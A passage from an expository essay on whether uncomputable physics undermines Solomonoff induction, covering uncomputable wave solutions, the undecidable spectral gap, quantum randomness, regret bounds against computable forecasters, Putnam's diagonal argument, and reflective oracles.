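The nth ripple is never higher than 2^(−n), so the first N ripples give the height of the whole wave to within 2^(−N). But its slope at r = 2π is 2^(−a(n)), which does not depend on how late the program halted. A program near the top of the list might halt after a billion years, and its ripple would be too low to notice but steep enough to change the total slope noticeably. The slopes add up to a number whose binary digit in place a is 1 if program a halts. A smooth cut-off keeps the ripples inside the shell without changing this total.

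The result depends on exact real numbers and on rough data. The slope of q varies continuously, but its curvature is unbounded because the ripples become ever finer. With distances in metres, the 36th ripple has a wavelength of about 10^(−10) metres, roughly the width of an atom, and no actual fluid can carry the ripples after it. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) proves that related wave problems are computable when a single bound covers the first and second derivatives of the starting data. In one dimension the waves do not focus, and the explicit formula in *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) does not use the slope of the starting shape. It averages two shifted copies of that shape and adds an integral of the starting velocity.

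Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asks whether someone could use such a wave to compute what a Turing machine cannot. Nobody can prepare the starting wave exactly, so the experimenter might try increasingly accurate approximations to its height. The results may not converge, because a change in the starting height too small to measure can greatly alter the height at the centre. They would converge if the experimenter also controlled the slope, but that would require knowing the uncomputable slope in advance. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, prove that a program can calculate the later wave from approximations to both the starting height and its slopes.

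Myrvold draws a general rule from cases like this. Pour-El and Richards proved that, under mild conditions, a linear equation turns all computable data into computable solutions exactly when small changes in the data cause only small changes in the solution. An experiment can test a numerical prediction only under the same condition, because its set-up always contains some error. Myrvold finds no exception in quantum mechanics. Some quantum probabilities are uncomputable, but the known example concerns an interval whose endpoint falls exactly on a possible measured value, so the slightest shift of the endpoint changes the probability greatly.

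Myrvold cautions that non-linear equations might behave differently, because their solutions could depend continuously on the data and still be uncomputable. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that the correct theory of quantum gravity will be non-algorithmic. Myrvold thinks a non-linear change to quantum mechanics is a plausible place for uncomputable physics, if there is any.

### Deciding whether a material has a spectral gap

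A quantum material's spectral gap is the difference in energy between its ground state, which has the lowest energy, and the next state up. A gapless material has a continuous range of energies immediately above the ground state. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between a material's neighbouring particles and always decide correctly whether the material has a gap.

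"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes, for each number n, a two-dimensional grid of particles with the same forces everywhere. If a universal Turing machine halts on input n, the infinite grid has a spectral gap of at least 1, in the model's units of energy. Otherwise the grid is gapless.

The forces encode the digits of n, and the lowest-energy arrangement encodes the history of a computation that reads those digits and runs the machine on them. Tiling rules built into the forces make this arrangement contain ever larger squares, each holding a copy of the computation with a tape as long as the square's side. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. The states that encode computations then lie far above a separate state of zero energy, which leaves a gap. If the machine never halts, those states stay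 low and fill the gap with a continuous range of energies.

The result depends on the grid being infinite. A computer can calculate the energies of any finite grid, and *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports the objection that this makes the undecidability meaningless. Cubitt and his co-authors point out that a growing finite grid can look gapless until it reaches some threshold size, when a gap of 1 appears. No program can compute this threshold from n in general, so extrapolating from smaller samples can fail.

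The material is still inside Solomonoff's class, because for any given n, one program calculates the energies of every finite sample, including the sudden appearance of the gap. A measurement can reveal a gap in a sample of a given size, but it cannot rule out a gap appearing in a larger one.

The original proof concerns finite samples of growing size with a chosen type of edge. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem remains undecidable for an infinite material with no edges. Their algorithm produces upper bounds that approach the true gap, but no general algorithm can produce lower bounds that do so. If the gap is guaranteed to be either zero or at least 1, a program can eventually confirm every case in which it is zero, just as a program can confirm that another program halts, but no program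 can confirm every case in which it is at least 1.

Xu and colleagues also discuss a magnet whose atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners. Large simulations first gave strong evidence of a gap, but later ones found signs that there was none. The question remains open, although the new algorithm proves that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. Nobody has shown that this particular question is undecidable.

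Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their 2015 proof are highly artificial, and they did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the forces. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that a later, one-dimensional version does not survive them. In that version, markers divide a chain of particles into segments, and each segment runs its own copy of the computation. A marker adds half a unit of energy, and its segment lowers the energy by that half unit plus a tiny amount, at most 1/2^(2^w) for a segment of w particles.

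Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a small extra energy, ε, to each marker. If ε is one millionth, it exceeds the bonus for every segment of five or more particles. Only computations that halt in less space can then affect the answer, and a program can find the answer by checking finitely many short chains. The one-dimensional result therefore depends on exact energies as well as infinite size. It is unclear whether a small change could also make the two-dimensional problem decidable, because its tiling pattern is much more rigid.

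### Uncomputable sequences from quantum measurements

Quantum measurements are a more plausible source of uncomputable data, because they need neither infinitely fine waves nor infinite materials. Suppose someone repeats a measurement with two equally likely outcomes and records the results as bits. Most infinite sequences cannot be generated by any program, so an endless series of independent fair bits has probability zero of being computable.

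In *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness*, Calude and Svozil make the stronger claim that certain sequences of quantum outcomes cannot be computable. They argue that if a program generated the outcomes, each would have a definite value before the measurement. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that not every quantum measurement can have such a value, provided that the value does not depend on which other measurements accompany it. In *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2012) strengthened the theorem to identify particular measurements that have no value in advance.

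The argument assumes that accompanying measurements do not affect the value, so it does not apply to theories in which they do. *A variant of the Kochen-Specker theorem localising value indefiniteness* (2015) adds that the result does not hold for systems with only two levels, which many quantum random number generators use.

Neither argument shows that Solomonoff's class leaves out the quantum world. The class lacks the deterministic hypothesis that predicts the exact sequence of outcomes, but it includes the fair-coin distribution, which has a short program and correctly gives each outcome a probability of one half.

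A sequence of quantum random bits is also useless as an oracle, because the bits have no known connection with any program. By a general theorem, if a program that uses fair coin tosses has a positive chance of printing one particular infinite sequence, some ordinary program can print that sequence without them. No ordinary program can print the record of which programs halt, so random bits cannot supply it. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023) reports that an analysis of quantum random sequences found no strong advantage from their incomputability.

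### Finite precision and computable rivals

Every measurement gives finitely many digits, so for any uncomputable theory, like Dai's box, there is always a computable one that fits all the data so far. For this reason, *What does it mean for a system to compute?* suggests treating the Church–Turing thesis as a question about whether anyone could ever confirm that a system can compute something a Turing machine cannot.

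The computable rival may be a much worse theory. Suppose a proposed law states that a constant of nature equals Ω, the halting probability, whose digits no program can compress. A computable rival that matches the first n digits needs about n bits of description, while the law stays the same length. The rival also doesn't help predict the next digit, and it has to be revised whenever measurements improve. If the constant's digits were the halting record instead, the counting recipe would give a much shorter rival.

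Physicists could count a measured digit as evidence for the law only if they had worked out that digit of Ω independently. Any list of true axioms that a program can generate is enough to prove the values of only finitely many digits of Ω. Beyond that point, better instruments would let physicists measure more digits but not test the law any further.

Some regularities can be tested without such a calculation. In *Hypercomputation*, Toby Ord imagines a mineral that forms rods of uncomputable length. If the rods are all the same length, measuring one helps to predict the others, although it doesn't settle any mathematical question. A Solomonoff learner could also discover this regularity, because a short program can copy the digits from one rod to the next. Compared with someone who knew the length in advance, the learner would lose at most about 3.3 bits the first time it saw each decimal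 digit, plus a fixed overhead. For a length measured to 12 digits, that is about 40 bits plus the overhead, whether or not the exact length is computable. The loss would keep growing only if the world kept producing new data by a rule that no program could follow.

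## Can a computable forecaster beat the Solomonoff mixture in an uncomputable world?

The Solomonoff mixture can be seen as a list of possible worlds or as a pool of forecasting rules. The list leaves out worlds with halting oracles or uncomputable constants, but this matters less if the mixture is a pool of forecasting rules. Yudkowsky took that second view in May 2009, when he replied to the argument from Berry's paradox that Dai had posted on a mailing list called One Logic. Yudkowsky wrote that the mixture is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution someone could put over the universe, and that it does not assume the universe itself is computable. A physicist who believes in uncomputable laws still has to make forecasts somehow, and if a program could reproduce those forecasts, the mixture already includes that program.

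Dai accepted part of this the next day, agreeing that a person whose thinking is computable could not beat the mixture in a prediction game, even by coming to believe in uncomputable physics. Over the next two weeks Dai looked for other ways a person might win, and the two argued about it again on LessWrong in 2010. Much of their disagreement was about what counts as winning.

### A bound that holds for any data

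Let ν be any computable forecaster and w its weight in the mixture M. By dominance, M(x) is at least w · ν(x) for every string x. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + log(1/w)

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and the first term on the right is the rival's, so the mixture's regret is at most log(1/w). This bound holds whether x came from a program, an oracle, or an opponent who read each forecast before choosing the next bit.

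A rival with a weight of 2^(−100) can beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total. Over a million forecasts, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bit per forecast. If the rival gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.7 every time, the mixture would do at least as well overall as a forecaster that always gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.69995.

In Sterkenburg's terms, the mixture may not be reliable in an uncomputable world, but it is still optimal, because no rival in the pool does much better. Sterkenburg compares the move from reliability to optimality with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible.

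A stronger guarantee would be that the mixture converges to the correct answers on every sequence where some computable rival does. Sterkenburg notes that this is too much to ask. Suppose a rival gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − 1/t at step t. Its forecasts keep improving, but its total log loss still grows by about one bit each time the sequence doubles in length. The bound would therefore allow the mixture to give the correct bit a probability close to 1 at nearly every step, but only one half at one step in every doubling, forever.

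### What the rival knew in advance

The bound is weak against rivals with long descriptions. A program that forecast as well as an experienced meteorologist might need billions of bits, so the bound would allow a regret of billions of bits, far more than is at stake in a lifetime of weather forecasts. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a sharper bound that counts only the part of the rival's code that helps with the data.

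They let q stand for all the information that the learner can consult, such as a library or a copy of the Web, and write M^q for a mixture whose programs can all read q. Let p be the rival's code, and let M^(p,q) be a mixture whose programs can read both. Up to a fixed constant, the regret of M^q against the rival on data x is at most

log( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) )

This is the number of bits the mixture would have saved on x if it had been able to read the rival's code. The proof adds one step to the dominance argument. A mixture that can read p can also run it, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival gives x.

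Suppose a rival's code includes a billion random bits that have nothing to do with the data. The older bound allows a regret of a billion bits, while the new bound does not count them. If the code instead contains the text of *Hamlet*, and the data are also *Hamlet*, the rival will do far better than a mixture without access to the play. Once the play is in q, most of that advantage disappears.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to produce a rival whose information about the data greatly exceeds the program's length. Building a rival that reliably beats M^q by a wide margin requires already knowing things about the data that are not in q.

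Ebtekar and colleagues also derive a bound for the case where a computable process generates the data. The mixture's expected total loss then exceeds that of any rival, computable or not, by at most about the length of the process's shortest description. They prefer the first bound, which allows any data but restricts the rivals, because people's knowledge limits the rivals they can build but not how complicated the world is.

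That preference assumes that a physical Church–Turing thesis holds for the people who build the rivals. Yudkowsky's reply needs a similar assumption, since it covers only people whose forecasts a program could reproduce. In a world with uncomputable physics, anyone defending either position would have to explain why human thought does not use the uncomputable processes.

Sterkenburg has a different reservation, that nobody could use the winning forecaster. A program can only approximate the mixture's forecasts, so a user would have to decide when to accept the latest approximation. If a program makes those decisions, the result is an ordinary computable forecaster without the guarantee. If no program could make them, the method is not really usable.

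### An opponent who makes every guess wrong

On 10 June 2009 Dai proposed a game in which a computable rival beats the mixture. A being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can do what no program can, chooses a sequence of bits. In each round the mixture and the rival both predict the next bit, and they are scored only on whether they are right. The being computes which bit the mixture gives the higher probability and produces the other one, so the mixture is wrong every time.

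The rival forecaster always predicts 0. Each bit is the opposite of the mixture's prediction, so the rival is right whenever the mixture predicts 1. This must happen infinitely often, because if the mixture predicted 0 in every round from some point on, all the later bits would be 1s, and the mixture would soon learn to predict 1.

Yudkowsky answered that the guarantee concerns probabilities, not guesses. He compared the game to a series of doors with a lady or a tiger behind each, arranged so that one decision procedure always finds the tiger. Almost any other procedure would do better, including always choosing the door on the right. But he expected the mixture's probabilities to approach 50 percent, so that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the doors as a fair coin.

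The bound shows he was right. Suppose the fair-coin rule has a weight of 2^(−10). The rule loses exactly one bit per round, so the mixture loses at most n + 10 bits over n rounds. The being always picks a bit that the mixture gives a probability of at most one half, so the mixture also loses at least one bit per round. Its losses in excess of one bit per round can therefore total at most 10 bits. When the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of 0.49, it loses about 0.0291 bits more than one, so it can give the actual bit a probability of 0.49 or less at most 343 times, however long the game lasts.

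The bound also implies that about half of the being's bits are 0s. If 60 percent of the first million were 0s, a rule that always gave 0 a probability of 0.6 would lose about 29,000 bits less than the fair coin. The mixture would then have to beat the coin by nearly as much, which is impossible because it loses at least one bit per round. The scores after a million rounds are therefore roughly as follows.

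| Forecaster | Wrong guesses | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff mixture | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1,000,010 |
| Fair coin, guessing at random | about 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 with probability 0.9 | about 500,000 | about 1,737,000 |
| 0 with certainty | about 500,000 | infinite |

The mixture's forecasts are almost the same as the fair coin's, but it does badly when it has to turn them into guesses, because probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 lead to opposite guesses. If it guessed by tossing a coin that the being could not foresee, it would be right about half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues use a similar example to show that their bound fails for counted errors. At least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time, although neither contains noticeable information about the sequence.

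Dai replied that counting errors is a reasonable test, since Marcus Hutter had proved bounds on the mixture's errors for computable worlds. Yudkowsky thought that a guarantee about probabilities should generally carry over to decisions when no superior intelligence opposes the learner, and he asked for a more natural example. Ebtekar and colleagues also consider the hostile sequence unnatural, because its construction depends on the mixture. They speculate that a bound might exist for other kinds of loss if it included the information about the data that can be obtained from the rival's code and a halting oracle together. Such a bound would allow large regret on the hostile sequence, which a halting oracle can help predict, but perhaps not on more ordinary sequences.

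### Bets with Busy Beaver payoffs

Dai's next examples use the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the most steps that any n-state Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870, and BB(6) is too large to write out in digits. The sequence eventually outgrows every computable function, because a computable upper bound on BB(n) could be used to solve the halting problem for these machines.

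On 11 June, Dai imagined a person who believes the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and who would win BB(101) units by correctly betting on 0. The person cannot calculate either number. But BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the bet is worth more than one unit on average, and the person can decide to take it.

The mixture does include a forecaster with this belief. At least one 100-state machine runs for exactly BB(100) steps, and its table of rules fits in about 1,730 bits. A program containing that table could run the machine, count the steps and forecast accordingly, even though nobody knows which table is right. The bound therefore limits the mixture's regret against this person to about 1,730 bits plus some overhead. In 2010 Dai changed the example to BB(2^100), which takes a few symbols to write but would need a table of around 10^32 bits. The bound still applies, but it is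 far too loose to be useful.

Even a tight bound on log loss would not protect someone making such bets. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 2^(−100) and 2^(−200) in each of a million rounds, and it never happens. Their total losses differ by about 10^(−24) of a bit. If a bet on the event paid 2^150 units, the first forecaster would pay up to 2^50 units for it, and the second only 2^(−50).

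Demski doubted that a comparison between unknown quantities could often guide action. Yudkowsky again asked for a case without a hostile superintelligence, and on 12 June Dai described one with modest payoffs. The player bets on each bit of a sequence made up of BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each written as that many 1s followed by a 0. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) units whatever the bit is. A bet on 0 pays one unit if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, so it is better only if the probability of 0 is above 2^(−100).

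Someone who knows how the sequence works should bet on 1 in every round after the first few numbers, because the next 0 is so far away that the tiny payments will add up to much more than one unit before it arrives.

The mixture does worse because it gives weight to every program that agrees with the sequence so far. Some of these programs put the next 0 after a run of 1s whose length is double the last run's length, or the square of it. These places have short descriptions given the earlier bits, so when the mixture reaches them it gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100), bets on 0, and gets nothing. The true place of the next 0 has no description that short, so the mixture bets on 1 when the 0 comes. This repeats in each run, so the mixture's total shortfall grows without limit.

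The runs in this game quickly become so long that mistakes are extremely rare. Dai therefore gave a second version, in which each run's length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier runs. Each run can then exceed the previous one by at most about 2^101.

This is consistent with the bound on log loss. Compare the mixture with a rule that always gives 0 a probability of 2^(−101), and so always bets on 1. The mixture loses slightly more than this rule each time it wrongly predicts a 0. The bound prevents these small losses from adding up forever unless the mixture offsets them elsewhere, which it can do when a 0 arrives. If it gives that 0 a probability of 2^(−100.5), its log loss is half a bit lower than the rule's, but it still bets on 1 and earns no extra money.

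The losses are tiny in practice. Each mistaken bet costs 2^(−100) units, so the mixture needs 2^100 mistakes to fall one unit behind, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion mistakes per second. But the game shows that, even without a hostile opponent, regret can be bounded in log loss while unbounded in money.

When Dai raised the game again in 2010, a reader objected that the person starts with an unfair advantage, since the mixture must work out the rule from nothing. Dai answered that the usual guarantee for computable worlds holds even against rivals with inside knowledge. The reader also pointed out that a long series of 1s might have some other cause, and that changing the mixture to suit Busy Beaver sequences would make it worse at predicting similar ones. Dai had written that such a change would surely be an improvement across all uncomputable universes, but withdrew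 the word "surely".

### Forecasts written as symbols

The person in the Busy Beaver game has an exact belief about every round i, namely that the probability of a 1 equals the ith bit of the sequence. No program can turn this belief into a series of numbers. Dai saw no reason not to count this belief as a forecast, and noted that the proofs that the mixture is optimal assume forecasts written as ordinary numbers.

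Suppose forecasters could describe the next digit of Ω, the halting probability, without computing it, and a referee with a halting oracle scored their descriptions. The forecast "the next digit is the next digit of Ω" would never lose anything, while the mixture would lose about one bit per digit. A computable program can print that forecast every time, so under this scoring a computable forecaster beats the mixture by an unlimited margin.

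But the program's user could not say whether the next digit was a 0 or a 1, or name a fair price for a bet on it. A symbolic forecast is useful only if the user can prove something from it, such as that always betting on 1 pays more than always betting on 0. Demski suggested treating these forecasts as incompletely specified probability distributions, since any logic can prove only some of the facts about them. Dai accepted that in many choices neither option would be provably better. Deciding those would take a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai did not have.

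A week later, Dai noticed a similar idea in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that could also make changes that were probably improvements, since people can do this.

The Busy Beaver game is a better argument for symbolic forecasts than the digits of Ω, because in the game the person can work out what to do from the proof. The game supports Dai's claim about decisions, but the bound still holds for numerical forecasts.

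### A person with a hypercomputer

Dai's earliest suggestion, from 29 May, was that someone might discover uncomputable physics and begin using it to think. This person would have an uncomputable prior and might beat the mixture. Dai also wondered whether a Bayesian agent could do the same by building an external hypercomputer, so that the agent and the device together acted as a larger agent with a different prior.

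If the mixture also receives the device's answers, a program in it can use them as the person does, just as with the aliens' box. If only the person receives them, the bound does not apply. For example, a halting oracle would let the person work out the hostile being's entire sequence in advance. After a million bits, the person's loss would be zero and the mixture's would be at least a million bits.

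Ebtekar and colleagues' version of the mixture can handle this case if the device's answers are part of q, the information the learner can consult. The sharper bound then covers rivals that use the same answers. A rival with a still more powerful device could again beat the mixture, so the guarantee always depends on what the learner can consult. Demski made the related point in 2009 that some uncomputable distributions dominate the Solomonoff mixture, so beating every computable rival is not enough to single it out as the best prior.

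A person without a hypercomputer could try to approach an uncomputable forecast through better and better approximations. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this achieves little in any realistic time. If the rival stops after a given number of steps, the result is computable, and its extra advantage over the mixture is at most the number of bits needed to specify a long enough running time. A few bits can specify an enormous time, so to gain 1,000 bits the rival would have to run for about as long as the slowest halting program of 1,000 bits.

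### Predictions and beliefs in the 2010 discussion

*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai, 2010) asks why people can make progress in philosophy. It gives an example of a mind that could be highly intelligent but unable to do so: an agent that maximises expected utility using a universal prior based on Turing machines. Such an agent could never realise that its prior was wrong, whereas people started without any concept of probability, arrived at the universal prior, and then began to doubt it.

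In the comments on the post, one reader argued that if the universe contained halting oracles, the agent would be stuck with false beliefs forever. Yudkowsky replied that the agent's predictions about an oracle, and about everything the oracle's answers bear on, would be as good as any human's, because "the human is in there somewhere." The reader came to agree, and corrected an earlier comment by pointing out that the prior is over programs that generate observations, not programs that define universes.

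Dai thought the 2009 exchange had already changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky said one part of it had seemed potentially convincing, namely that in an uncomputable world, an agent that represented its beliefs in logic might sometimes make better decisions than one that used the mixture, provided its goals also referred to the world in logical terms. He did not think such an agent would make better predictions of what it observed. Dai answered that the agent could also do better on a statement such as "this black box is a halting oracle", though he conceded that this is not technically a prediction of sensory experience.

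The concession leaves little to dispute about the bound. If an agent cares only about forecasting its observations, matching every computable rival is about the best it can do, even though on a sequence like the digits of Ω this is no better than guessing at random. But the AI in Dai's story must also decide whether the aliens' claim is true, and the bound does not help it do that.

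## A sequence computed to defeat the forecaster

The being who made the Solomonoff mixture guess wrong every time needed a hypercomputer, because no program can compute the mixture's forecasts. But if people can run a forecaster, an ordinary program can run it too, find which bit it gives the lower probability at each step, and output that bit. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the forecaster never learns to predict it.

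The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg's *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* explains that Putnam concluded no such measure could adequately reconstruct inductive reasoning. Putnam used a simple language with one predicate, G. Objects arrive in a fixed order and each either has G or lacks it, so the observations form a stream of bits.

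### Defeating Laplace's rule

Putnam required a universal method of induction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short modern proof that no method meets both requirements. Given any computable forecaster, the proof constructs a sequence by computing the forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half.

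Laplace's rule belongs to the family of methods that Carnap studied. After n bits, k of them 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. A Bayesian learner who starts with belief spread evenly over every possible bias of a coin makes the same forecasts. The table shows the first six steps of the construction, where the next bit is 0 whenever the forecast is exactly one half.

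| Bits so far | Forecast that the next bit is 1 | Next bit | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.585 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.322 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.222 |

The defeating sequence alternates between 0 and 1. After 100 terms, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of about 103 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits from always forecasting even odds, while a rule that predicts the alternation with certainty has zero loss.

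Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem, because the construction produces a defeating sequence for every computable forecaster. Suppose a new forecaster gives half its weight to the alternating sequence and half to Laplace's rule. It assigns probability 3/4 to a first bit of 0, so the construction begins with a 1. That bit rules out the alternating sequence and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the construction continues with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

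Some forecasters give probabilities that are not simple fractions, and a program cannot always tell whether such a number is exactly one half. The program can instead calculate the forecast to within 0.01 and choose the bit that looks less likely. The forecaster then gives that bit a probability of at most 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits per observation.

The defeating sequence is hardly more complicated than the forecaster, since a program that generates it needs only the forecaster's code and a few extra lines. The forecaster's loss on this sequence grows forever, but if the program is 10,100 bits long, the Solomonoff mixture loses at most about 10,100 bits in total.

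### How Solomonoff and Levin avoid the argument

A mixture of all computable distributions would detect every computable pattern. By Putnam's argument, that mixture cannot be computable. Each of its members is computable, but no algorithm can list exactly the computable distributions.

A simpler case shows why. No program can list exactly the programs that turn a whole number into a whole number and always give an answer. Suppose one could. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be the functions that the listed programs compute, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A program can compute g and always gives an answer, so g must be fₘ for some m. But then g(m) = fₘ(m) + 1 = g(m) + 1, which is impossible.

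The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that run forever. To find g(m), the program at position m has to run itself on m, which requires running itself on m again, and so on, so it never produces a value. Levin's version of Solomonoff's theory avoids the contradiction in the same way, by keeping the machines that get stuck.

The escape works for the probabilities of whole strings but not for forecasts, which are ratios of those probabilities. Suppose a program currently estimates the probability of a string x as 0.02 and the probability of x followed by a 1 as 0.01. Its forecast of a 1 is then 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. If the program finds new inputs that add 0.02 to the probability of x followed by a 0, the forecast falls to 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. If it later finds inputs that add 0.04 to the probability of x followed by a 1, the forecast rises to 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63.

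Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approach the forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that again builds a defeating sequence. If such a program existed, one could use it to search for a number of 1s after which the mixture gives another 1 a probability above one half. The search would succeed, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the mixture learns every computable sequence. One would then write that many 1s, followed by a 0, and start a new search from there.

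The finished sequence is also computable, so the mixture should learn it. But the mixture gives each of these 0s a probability below one half, and there are infinitely many of them, which contradicts the mixture's guarantee.

The mixture's forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the correct value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell in general how far off the current guess is.

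### The same gap at every higher level

Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's original construction still works if every limit-computable forecaster counts as a legitimate method, provided the construction uses a halting oracle. The oracle can calculate any limit-computable forecast to the required accuracy, so for every such forecaster there is a limit-computable sequence that defeats it.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states the general pattern for any oracle whose answers are fixed. One can mix all the semimeasures that are semicomputable with the oracle, but the mixture's forecasts are not computable with that oracle. A stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that use the first, can compute them. But the stronger oracle also makes more hypotheses available, and it cannot compute the forecasts of the best mixture over this larger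 class. Dai found the same pattern in priors based on increasingly powerful computers.

### Approximations that never agree

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that supporters of Solomonoff's theory cannot combine their answers to two common complaints. The first complaint is that nobody can compute the mixture, and supporters reply that programs can approximate it. Critics also object that the mixture depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Supporters reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because the forecasts of any two Solomonoff mixtures converge with probability one on data from any computable process. But as Sterkenburg summarises the dilemma, two computable approximations need not converge on the same forecasts, even when a computable process generates the data.

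Putnam's construction gives an example of two forecasters that receive the same data and disagree more and more. The first is a computable approximation p, and D is the sequence that defeats it. The second starts with half its weight on D and half on p. When the data follow D, the first never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. The second gives it a probability above 99.9 percent after ten bits and approaches certainty as the data continue.

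Sterkenburg notes that for any computable forecaster, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation under which that forecaster counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture. This includes the second forecaster, though calling it an approximation may seem unfair. Excluding it would require an argument for a particular universal machine, but convergence was supposed to make that choice unimportant.

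Solomonoff replied in 1997 that the uncomputable theory can still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that make predictions. Sterkenburg compares this to work in epistemology on norms of rationality that people can approach but never meet. A designer can limit the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, then relax the limits as more computing power becomes available.

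Sterkenburg doubts that the standard gives much guidance. It does not determine which approximation is better at any finite stage, and every approximation lacks the universal reliability that made the mixture attractive. In Sterkenburg's view, the standard offers little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. That may be too harsh on the approximations, since a limited mixture keeps its regret bound against every forecaster it includes, and a designer can know exactly which ones those are. Still, the bound gives no reason to expect two designers with different limits to agree.

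### Learners that try to predict each other

People sometimes act in ways that defeat a particular forecaster, so a sequence built to do this is less contrived than it looks. Nothing suggests that the weather or the stars behave this way. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player predicts the second's choices with a computable method that the second can run, the second can use Putnam's construction to win every round.

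The first player's hypotheses did not include such an opponent. If both players try to model each other, the first must simulate the second, who is simulating the first, and so on. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of research on the problem, describes this as an infinite regress.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who avoid the regress can learn to predict one another. In their model, players repeat a known game forever, and each acts optimally given their beliefs. Each player's beliefs also contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive prior probability, however small, on the strategies that the others actually use. Under these conditions, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

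It is hard to find a class of strategies that satisfies the condition. The class must contain the best strategy for a player who holds beliefs over the class, since the other players may be reasoning in the same way. Each player's learning problem is therefore realizable only if the class contains learners like that player.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. All but one of the strategies cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The remaining strategy has no chosen round and defects only after the opponent does. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies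 the opponent is using, at least one strategy in the class is a best reply.

If one adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains the best reply to every belief. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

### An oracle that may answer at random

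Leike and colleagues built a much larger class using reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs can toss coins and query the same oracle.

The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability. Some programs may never output anything, and the oracle may assign their missing probability to either output, as long as its answers are consistent.

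A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite. A definite yes makes it output 0 and a definite no makes it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. If the program queries about a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle can answer yes 70 percent of the time, so that the program outputs 1 exactly 30 percent of the time.

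The program Contrary ruled out a halting oracle with the same trick, but a reflective oracle survives because it can answer at random.

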